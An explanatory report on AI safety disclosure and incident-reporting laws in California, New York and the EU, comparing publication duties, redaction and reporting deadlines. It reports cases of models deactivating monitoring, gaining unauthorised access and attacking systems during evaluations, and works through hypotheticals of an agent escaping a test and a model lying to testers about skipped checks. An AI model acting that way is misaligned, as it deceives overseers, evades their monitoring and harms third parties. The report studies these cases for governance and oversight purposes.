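# Mandatory safety disclosure laws and who reports AI misbehaviour first

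## Which laws require AI developers to disclose, and what counts as reporting first?

Mandatory safety disclosure laws require companies that build the most capable AI models to publish documents about the models' risks and to tell a public authority when certain things go wrong. The most developed such laws are in California, New York and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies much of the Californian law and applies from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots), and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with them.

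All of these rules put their heaviest duties on a few companies. The two state laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed the computing threshold by October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected the other large laboratories to follow soon. The EU sets a lower threshold for its strictest duties, at 10^25 operations.

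### Misbehaviour, and who finds it

AI misbehaviour is conduct by a model that neither its developer nor its user asked for and that they would stop if they saw it, such as deceiving its supervisors, switching off monitoring, or entering a computer without permission. Talking a chatbot into helping with a fraud is misuse by a person, though the disclosure laws touch on both.

In a small, early example, testers led OpenAI's 2024 model o1 to believe that it would be shut down if it acted on its goal and that someone was monitoring its actions. In 5% of cases it tried to deactivate the monitoring. OpenAI published the figure itself, drawing on work by the outside researcher Alexander Meinke and his colleagues. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cited the result as a warning about oversight but judged that the behaviour probably posed no immediate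 risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists more recent cases of models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

The developer is usually best placed to notice misbehaviour, because it holds the logs and only it can watch a model used solely inside the company. Outsiders come next, including researchers who probe a released model, users who get a strange answer, and victims whose systems a model has entered. Bommasani and colleagues observed that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify a technology's harms, and therefore wanted much of the disclosure to be public. Public authorities can also look for misbehaviour themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, found models from the Chinese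 company DeepSeek far easier to hijack than comparable American ones.

### Four moments, and two ways of being first

Accounts of AI incidents often do not separate four events: the model misbehaves, its developer notices, someone tells a regulator, and someone tells the public. The misbehaviour has to come first, but the others can follow in any order, days or months apart, and some may never happen.

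The first public report is the earliest public statement that a particular misbehaviour happened, whoever makes it. The first notice to a regulator is the earliest report of that misbehaviour to a public authority, and it may stay confidential. The developer's own discovery is a separate event that may come before or after both.

An invented case shows how much these dates can differ. On 1 March an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) breaks out of a developer's test and into another firm's server. The firm finds the intrusion on 4 March and describes it in a blog post on 6 March, without knowing the cause. On 10 March the developer's engineers trace it to their own model. The developer notifies the state on 20 March and publishes an account on 1 April. The victim made the first public report, on 6 March, although it did not identify a model as the cause.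 The developer gave the first notice to a regulator, on 20 March. The date the public learned that a model was responsible should be recorded separately.

If this break-in had also met California's narrow definition of a reportable incident, the developer would have complied in full, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a company 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, and ten had passed. The public would still have heard about it from the victim two weeks before the state heard from anyone.

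Because the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its models poorly can go a long time without having to report. The law partly addresses this by letting other people report too. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports and runs a portal that, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, is open to both developers and the public. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

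Anyone can look up the date of a first public report. But California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders will generally learn the date of a first notice to the state only if the developer or the state chooses to reveal it.

### Disclosure while it was voluntary

SB 53 was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Before it, companies disclosed mainly through system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, behaviour and safeguards, usually published with the model. A safety framework is a standing policy that explains which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, several of the largest developers also promised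 governments that they would test their models and set safety protocols.

Under this arrangement, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Much of Bommasani and colleagues' evidence of growing risk came from such disclosures.

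Developers decided what to test, what to publish and when. A system card normally accompanies a release, so misbehaviour by an unreleased model could easily go unmentioned. The quality of disclosure also varied widely. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on what they disclosed. On average, they scored 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for the effects of their models in use. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, contrasted Anthropic, which already published detailed risk assessments, with xAI, which was criticised for opaque testing after its chatbot Grok went offline for producing antisemitic content.

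Outsiders and employees might have filled the gaps, but both had reasons to be cautious. Companies' terms of service often prohibited safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent testing. In May 2024 OpenAI faced a backlash for pressing departing staff to sign agreements that would have barred them from criticising the company.

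### From the SB 1047 veto to the RAISE Act

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, went beyond disclosure. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required third-party audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Tran, Newsom shared the bill's aim but considered it a blanket restriction that didn't suit the pace of the technology. He then asked a group of researchers for advice, and they published their final report on 17 June 2025.

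Bommasani and colleagues summed up the reasoning of that report as "trust but verify". They argued that policymakers face an evidence dilemma. If policymakers act early they may impose useless rules, and if they wait for proof the harm may already have happened. The trust lies in relying on developers for evidence, because they know most about their own models. Requiring them to share it is the least burdensome way to get it, since they already produce much of it for internal use. Verification is needed because companies sometimes distort what they know. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed uncertainty, and tobacco firms suppressed independent research. Bommasani and colleagues did not attribute the same motives to AI developers, but they concluded that disclosure needs independent evaluators, protection for whistleblowers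 and a system for reporting incidents. They left open whether any particular bill supplied these.

On 9 July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to apply the report and turn developers' voluntary promises into law. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

The enacted law is stronger on trust than on verification. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that legislators removed a requirement for outside audits of some systems before passing it. The law still has several weaker checks. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments. Employees who work on serious risks can report them without retaliation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.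 Ziosi nonetheless says SB 53 lets government bodies verify companies' claims, but adds that California still has to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Singer was a lead writer of both the 2025 report and the Carnegie study, so the favourable part of that judgement comes partly from the designers of the approach.

The EU instead set duties for general-purpose models in its AI Act, a binding regulation from 2024. In July 2025 it added a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet those duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may also show compliance by other suitable means, so those that don't sign must still meet every duty in the Act.

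New York came last, with the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and signed on condition that legislators would change it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that they also gave rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services. The text from the New York State Senate repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with a new one, so accounts of the RAISE Act from before March 2026 can describe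 rules that never took effect.

| Instrument | Status | Adopted | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding | 2024 | New models from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 by 2 August 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | July 2025 | No deadline of its own; one way to meet the Act's duties |
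| SB 53 (California) | Binding | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Binding | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

For the first seven months of 2026, SB 53 was the only one of these laws that an authority could enforce. Developers of newer models had duties under EU law, but the European Commission could not yet demand information or order a recall. Any test of the laws over that period therefore mostly tests California's. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, so the two states' dates are less certain.

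### Three predictions

The case for the laws rests on the prediction that they will make disclosure more complete. The California Legislature found that major developers already published frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. If the prediction is right, companies that used to publish little should now publish risk assessments, and those that already disclosed well should not cut back. Developers should also more often be the first to publicly report their own models' misbehaviour, including misbehaviour inside the company. The prediction would look weaker if victims and researchers were still the first to report incidents that a developer had known about for weeks.

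Disclosure may also become more formulaic. Some scholars speak of "transparency washing", the pursuit of openness that changes nothing of substance. Bommasani and colleagues respond that public documents held to clear standards give journalists, researchers and officials something to act on. Still, a developer that has covered every heading the law requires has little legal reason to add an awkward finding. The penalty for false statements also gives its lawyers some reason to prefer general statements, although the law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Signs of formulaic disclosure would be documents that follow the order of the statute, repeat passages from one model to the next, and grow longer without new tests or results. Longer documents with more findings specific to each model would be evidence against it.

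The third prediction is that discoveries will move into confidential channels. California's legislators justified keeping incident reports secret on the ground that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption doesn't stop a company from publishing the same facts, but once a developer has told the state, it may feel that it has done its duty. The clearest sign of this shift would be a growing gap between first notices and first public reports. Another would be a type of incident that used to appear in system cards and now appears only in official statistics. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so it may be hard to identify any single case.

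All three could happen at once. A developer might publish a fuller risk assessment than before, arrange it under the statute's headings, and report an incident only to Cal OES. Readers would then learn more about the company's tests but less about its incidents. The share of known incidents that developers reported first, and how long they took to report them, are better measures than the total number of reports. Ziosi expects incidents to become more frequent as capabilities improve, which would raise the total even if developers were no more candid than in 2025.

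## What must developers publish, and what may they leave out?

SB 53 makes a large frontier developer publish one frontier AI framework covering all its frontier models and a transparency report for each model it releases. A frontier developer below the $500 million revenue threshold has to publish only a short version of the report. New York's legislators copied both requirements almost word for word into the RAISE Act. Companies that follow the EU Code write more detailed documents than either state requires, but they write them for the AI Office and publish summaries only in some cases.

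In both state laws, the safety content of these documents covers only catastrophic risk. To meet that definition, the harm must be large enough and must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. A model that gives thousands of people bad medical advice does none of these, so its developer can leave the problem out of everything SB 53 requires it to publish.

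### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must post its framework prominently on its website and describe how it approaches ten matters:

- building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
- setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
- applying safeguards in response to those tests
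- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
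- governing itself internally so that staff carry all this out
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight

The California Legislature let companies decide how to address each item on its list of required disclosures. The list doesn't set a capability threshold, prescribe a test or require developers to hire an outside evaluator. A company that relied entirely on its own staff could probably meet the requirement to describe its approach to using third parties by saying so.

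A large developer must, however, "implement" and "comply with" its own framework, so whatever it writes there is binding. If it promises an outside review before every release and then skips one, it has broken state law. That gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. The rule on changes gives companies a reason to keep the promises they have made, because they must explain in public why they dropped one. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

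### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The basic version must include the developer's web address, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items is a safety finding, and all of them could fit on a short product page.

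Large frontier developers must add summaries of four more things:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps they took to follow the framework for that model

Developers may put these disclosures in a system card. Legislators encouraged them to match or exceed industry best practice, but did not require it or define "summaries". A developer can therefore probably report that a model stayed below a danger threshold without giving the scores, or describe a month of outside testing in one sentence.

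A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. A model that only the company's own staff use therefore never needs a transparency report, however capable it is. The company sends Cal OES confidential summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

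SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to revise a transparency report when it learns something new. It requires another report only when the company releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version, and the company's own framework explains how it decides what is substantial. If engineers find two months after release that the model hides mistakes from users, the company doesn't have to issue a new report, though separate rules about incidents may require it to tell a regulator.

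### Redaction, silence and false statements

A developer may redact a document it publishes under SB 53 when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It does not have to get permission first or send the unredacted version to the state.

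Redaction is the more visible way to leave something out. If testers found that a model could help with one step in making a pathogen, the developer could black out that step and say it had done so for public safety, so readers would know that something was missing. If the developer instead compressed fifty tests into one paragraph, it might leave out far more, and the law wouldn't require it to mention the omitted results, because the redaction rule only covers information that a developer removes from a document.

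The main limit on selective writing is the ban on materially false or misleading statements. It covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, and what large developers say about whether they are following their framework. On its face, the ban applies outside the required documents too, including to blog posts and executives' interviews. Statements are exempt only if they were both reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest belief is not enough if no competent engineer would have held it.

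A developer that publishes nothing about a test has made no statement about it. The word "misleading" may still cover some omissions, because a selective account can mislead even when each sentence is true. A system card that reported nine reassuring tests and left out an alarming tenth test of the same danger would be a natural target for such a claim. It is unclear how far a court would take that argument.

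AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law's full text, lists four grounds for a penalty: failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. The amount depends on severity, with a maximum of $1 million. For the smallest company the law can fine, with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can bring the case, so a journalist or rival who notices a missing risk summary can complain but cannot sue for the penalty.

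A smaller frontier developer must publish the seven basic items and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but it faces no penalty under this clause for failing to do either. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in such a contract could override a duty to publish.

### What New York changes

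California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. The ten matters, the seven basic items, the four summaries, the redaction rules and the ban on false statements all match. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, calls the requirements identical, but one phrase differs. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each matter, while the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's attorney general could use those words to challenge a framework that lists a topic with little detail, though no one has tested them yet.

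New York requires a filing that California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must give the company's names and addresses, three contact people, and its main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, and everyone who did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

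The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. The list should show outsiders which companies accept that they are large frontier developers, which outsiders currently have to infer from estimates of revenue and computing power. The statement doesn't have to include any safety information, although the office may ask for further information. Large developers also pay a proportionate share of the office's running costs. A company that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, on top of any fees it owes.

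New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if a company fails to publish, makes false statements or breaches its own framework. The 2025 version of the law set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Like California, New York gives private parties no right to sue. Law firms differ on who faces these penalties. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes them as applying to large frontier developers, while Davis Wright Tremaine lists them among the provisions for every frontier developer. New York exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, but California does not.

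The most important difference may be the power to make rules. Wiley notes that the New York office can add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, including requirements about what a company discloses after a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Cal OES has no comparably broad power. California would therefore generally need a new statute to expand what companies must publish. If New York required more and a company published it on its website, readers everywhere could see it.

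### The EU documents and the AI Office

The EU Code's safety chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the chapter as commitments that a company takes on by signing. Each signatory must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also consider whether its model creates other risks, such as those to privacy or public mental health. The Code has no equivalent of the 50-casualty line.

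A signatory writes a Framework similar to the Californian one, but has less choice over its contents. For each named risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It must say what safeguards each tier will need and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached. It must finalise the Framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

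For each model the signatory also writes a Model Report, and here the gap between what a regulator sees and what the public sees is widest. The report contains:

- a detailed justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail
- all test results relevant to the systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests
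- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality
- the techniques the company plans to use to develop the model over the next six months

A Californian transparency report can legally omit the second, third and fifth of these. The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security laws require it. If the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim version straight away. The company must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

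The public gets less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, a signatory publishes summarised versions of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards, but a published Model Report summary must include a high-level description of the risk results and the safeguards. The Code does not specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the company makes the first judgement. A company could also meet its duty to the AI Office by publishing the full report and sending the office a link, but the Code does not require this.

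A company need not publish a summary for a model it considers "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the two models that could materially raise the risk. Minor releases will often qualify, but a company's most capable new model normally won't.

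Under the Code, information can also reach the public through outside evaluators. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on testing and disclosure, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. Samwald and colleagues gave outsiders some protection to publish what a developer leaves out. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties but gives them no right to publish.

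### Who signed the Code

The European Commission listed 21 full signatories to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of 9 September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on copyright and on transparency, which is mainly about documenting models. It said it "supports AI safety", The Standard reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The Commission expects xAI to show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules. xAI has made the same commitments on safety documents as OpenAI and Anthropic.

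Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Companies that don't sign must still follow the AI Act, but they aren't bound by the Code's specific promises, including the public summary and the 30-day limit on delaying evaluators. A Meta model above California's computing threshold would still need a transparency report there.

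The Code carries no fines of its own, but Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, far above either state's maximum for a single violation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Under the Code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

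### A model that lies to its testers

A hypothetical case shows how these rules apply. A large frontier developer that has signed the Code is about to release a model. In about two of every hundred test attempts, the model reports running a set of checks that it skipped. The safety team concludes that the problem is unrelated to weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The company would prefer not to publish the finding.

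In California, none of the seven basic items covers the finding. The four summaries might, depending on how the company's own framework classifies the behaviour. If the framework treats lying as a question of product quality, like a tendency to get dates wrong, the test was not a catastrophic-risk assessment and the company can leave the result out. If the framework lists deceiving testers among the signs that a model might evade control, the 2% figure is a result of an assessment under the framework, and the company has to summarise it even if it judged the risk to be low.

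A company could therefore reduce what it has to publish by leaving deception out of its framework. If the framework already covers deception, removing it would probably be a material change, which the company would have to publish and justify within 30 days.

The company can stay silent, but the ban on false statements limits what it can claim. If it wrote in its system card that the model reported its actions honestly throughout the safety tests, the claim would be false. Its lawyers might reply that honesty in routine tests is irrelevant to catastrophic risk, so the ban does not apply. The attorney general could reasonably answer that tests for dangerous capabilities depend on the model making a real attempt and reporting truthfully, and that a model that lies about skipped checks may also hide what it can do. On that view, the safety team's conclusion was itself doubtful, and the company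 would have to show that relying on it was reasonable as well as sincere.

If the company also used the model extensively for its own work, its framework would have to describe how it manages the risk of the model evading oversight. The company would send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of that risk, but the public would not see it. Whether the lying also counts as a critical safety incident depends on a separate, narrower definition. A frontier developer with revenue below the threshold would not have to publish anything about the finding.

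The answer will be almost the same in New York. The company would have to explain "in detail" how it handles the risk of a model circumventing oversight, which would make it a little harder to avoid the subject of deception. The new office could also issue regulations requiring companies to publish findings like this one.

Under the EU Code, the company would have much more trouble keeping the finding from the regulator. Samwald and colleagues define deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour aimed at evading oversight. The company could argue that two lies in a hundred attempts are not systematic, but the Code lists deception as one way loss of control can arise. Every signatory must assess loss of control, whatever its safety team thinks of a particular model. The Model Report must also describe the model's propensities, or behavioural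 tendencies, and include all test results relevant to systemic risk. If the record of a particular lie materially helps explain the risk, the company must provide that too. The AI Office should therefore almost certainly receive the finding.

The public might not learn that a model had lied to its testers. The company would publish a summary only if it considered one necessary, and a high-level description of the results could reduce the lying to a sentence about "reliability in testing". The company would struggle to claim the exemption for similarly safe models, because a new tendency to lie to testers could raise the risk. The claim would be easier to make if the older reference model had lied just as often. An outside evaluator who found the same behaviour after release could publish it, in most cases after a delay of at most 30 business days.

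None of the three regimes clearly requires this developer to publish the finding. In 2024, before any of these duties applied, OpenAI published its figure for o1's attempts to switch off monitoring, and a developer today could also choose to publish. The New York rules in the table below take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Regime and document | Audience | Timing | Permitted omissions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
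| SB 53: frontier AI framework (large developers) | Public | Standing document; yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance, with reasons | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: transparency report (all frontier developers) | Public | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model | Same redactions; findings outside catastrophic-risk assessments; smaller developers may omit all risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
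| RAISE Act: framework and transparency report | Public | As in California | As in California, but the framework must be "in detail" | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| RAISE Act: disclosure statement (large developers) | Department of Financial Services, which publishes a list of filers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York; renewal every two years | No required safety content | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |
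| EU Code: Framework | AI Office | Final at least two weeks before market release; to the AI Office within five business days | None | None in the Code; AI Act fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code: Model Report | AI Office | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Only what national security laws require | As above |
| EU Code: summaries of both | Public | No fixed date | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information; the whole summary if unnecessary or if the model is similarly safe or safer | As above |

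## Which incidents must be reported to a regulator, and how fast?

In California and New York, the developer whose model lied to its testers probably would not have to report the lying to a public authority. Both states require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but they define the term too narrowly to cover most misbehaviour. The EU's term, "serious incident", is broader because a single death can qualify, but it also excludes most misbehaviour that harms nobody.

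### The four categories in the state laws

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any one of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the altering or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

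The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same four categories, and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

Every category of reportable incident except deception requires actual harm. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer has nothing to report until someone uses the stolen model in a way that injures a person. One injury is enough, even if it isn't serious, but by then the developer may be unable to connect the injury to the theft.

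Property damage alone makes an incident reportable only if it results from a catastrophic risk and exceeds $1 billion, not counting any fall in share value. If a model attacked a bank's computers without human supervision and caused $900 million in losses, those losses alone would not make the attack reportable. The wording is less clear about casualties. If a model gave expert help with a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, and the attack killed ten, the state could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised, since the risk was real and harm followed. The developer could answer that such a risk materialises only when more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, which is the more natural reading.

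A loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person, but neither state defines "loss of control". The term probably covers a model that ignores a command to stop, but probably not one that misreads a sensor and gives a bad instruction, even if the instruction kills someone.

Legislators added some of SB 53's harm requirements late, to answer opponents. One change limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The bill's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that leads only to property loss and applies to models below the computing threshold. An employee who works on preventing such thefts can therefore qualify for protection, although the company would not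 have to report the theft.

### Deception against the developer

The deception category applies even when the model has harmed nobody, so it is the only one through which a state could learn of a danger before the first injury. An event must meet all of the category's conditions, and several of them are open to argument.

The model must use "deceptive techniques", which neither state defines. Altering a log clearly qualifies. Leaving an embarrassing step out of a progress report might qualify, or might be ordinary sloppiness. The model must also use these techniques against the frontier developer. If a model working for a bank copies account holders' files and hides this from the bank, the category applies only if the model also deceived the developer.

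The deception must serve "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring, which suggests a purpose. Engineers would have to infer it from the model's written reasoning, if the company keeps it, or from the model's conduct. An agent that deletes a log while clearing disk space has probably not subverted anything, but if its reasoning mentioned that the log would expose an earlier action, the company would have trouble calling the deletion an accident.

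The reporting requirement excludes a model's deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 tried to switch off its monitoring is the sort of case legislators excluded. Without the exception, a company that tested for deception might have to report to the state each time it found some, which would give it a reason to test less. But the exception depends on the evaluation's purpose, so on a natural reading it doesn't apply when a model deceives its monitors during a test of its hacking skills. This matters for OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

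The last condition is the hardest to apply. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the law sets no baseline. A company could compare the risk with its own last assessment, with the previous model, or with what the public already knows. Under the first option, a company that has already recorded that its models sometimes evade monitoring could treat the next case as nothing new, so a more candid assessment would leave it with fewer incidents to report. A regulator would probably reject that reading, but it would first have to learn of the incident.

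Under this condition, the company in the earlier example could decline to report its lying model if its safety team saw no link to catastrophic risk, even though the tests were not designed to make the model lie. An outside official would learn of that conclusion only if the company chose to file a report, an employee came forward, or the attorney general investigated.

### Serious incidents in the EU

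The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quoted the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

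If a chatbot gives a patient dangerously wrong advice about a medicine and the patient dies, the death can be a serious incident in the EU. In California the developer would not have to report it, because nobody lost control of the model and only one person died.

Legislators wrote this definition of "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning finished products, but they also used the term in the duties of providers of general-purpose models. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic study, calls this a contradiction. It also observes that the Act is built around risk but defines a serious incident as an outcome that has already happened. On that reading, EU law excludes near misses, as California's harm-based categories do.

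Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu refers to incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, so an accident during testing can count. The Act sets no deadline in days for these providers.

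The Code of Practice supplies the numbers. Under its Commitment 9, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories must track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life. Samwald and colleagues set the deadline for a first report by the type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
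| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A death gets a longer deadline than a power cut, perhaps because an authority can still contain an ongoing infrastructure failure or breach. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances". Meta, which refused to sign the Code, must report without undue delay but has not promised to meet these deadlines.

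### When each clock starts

In California, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. The law doesn't define discovery, so it is unclear whether the 15 days start when one engineer sees the evidence or when the company decides that the event qualifies. Developers will probably prefer the second reading.

The New York State Senate's text leaves less room for delay. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe one has. The second test stops a company from postponing its decision indefinitely. The text doesn't state which test controls when they give different dates, but the reasonable-belief test would have little purpose if a company could always wait for its own determination.

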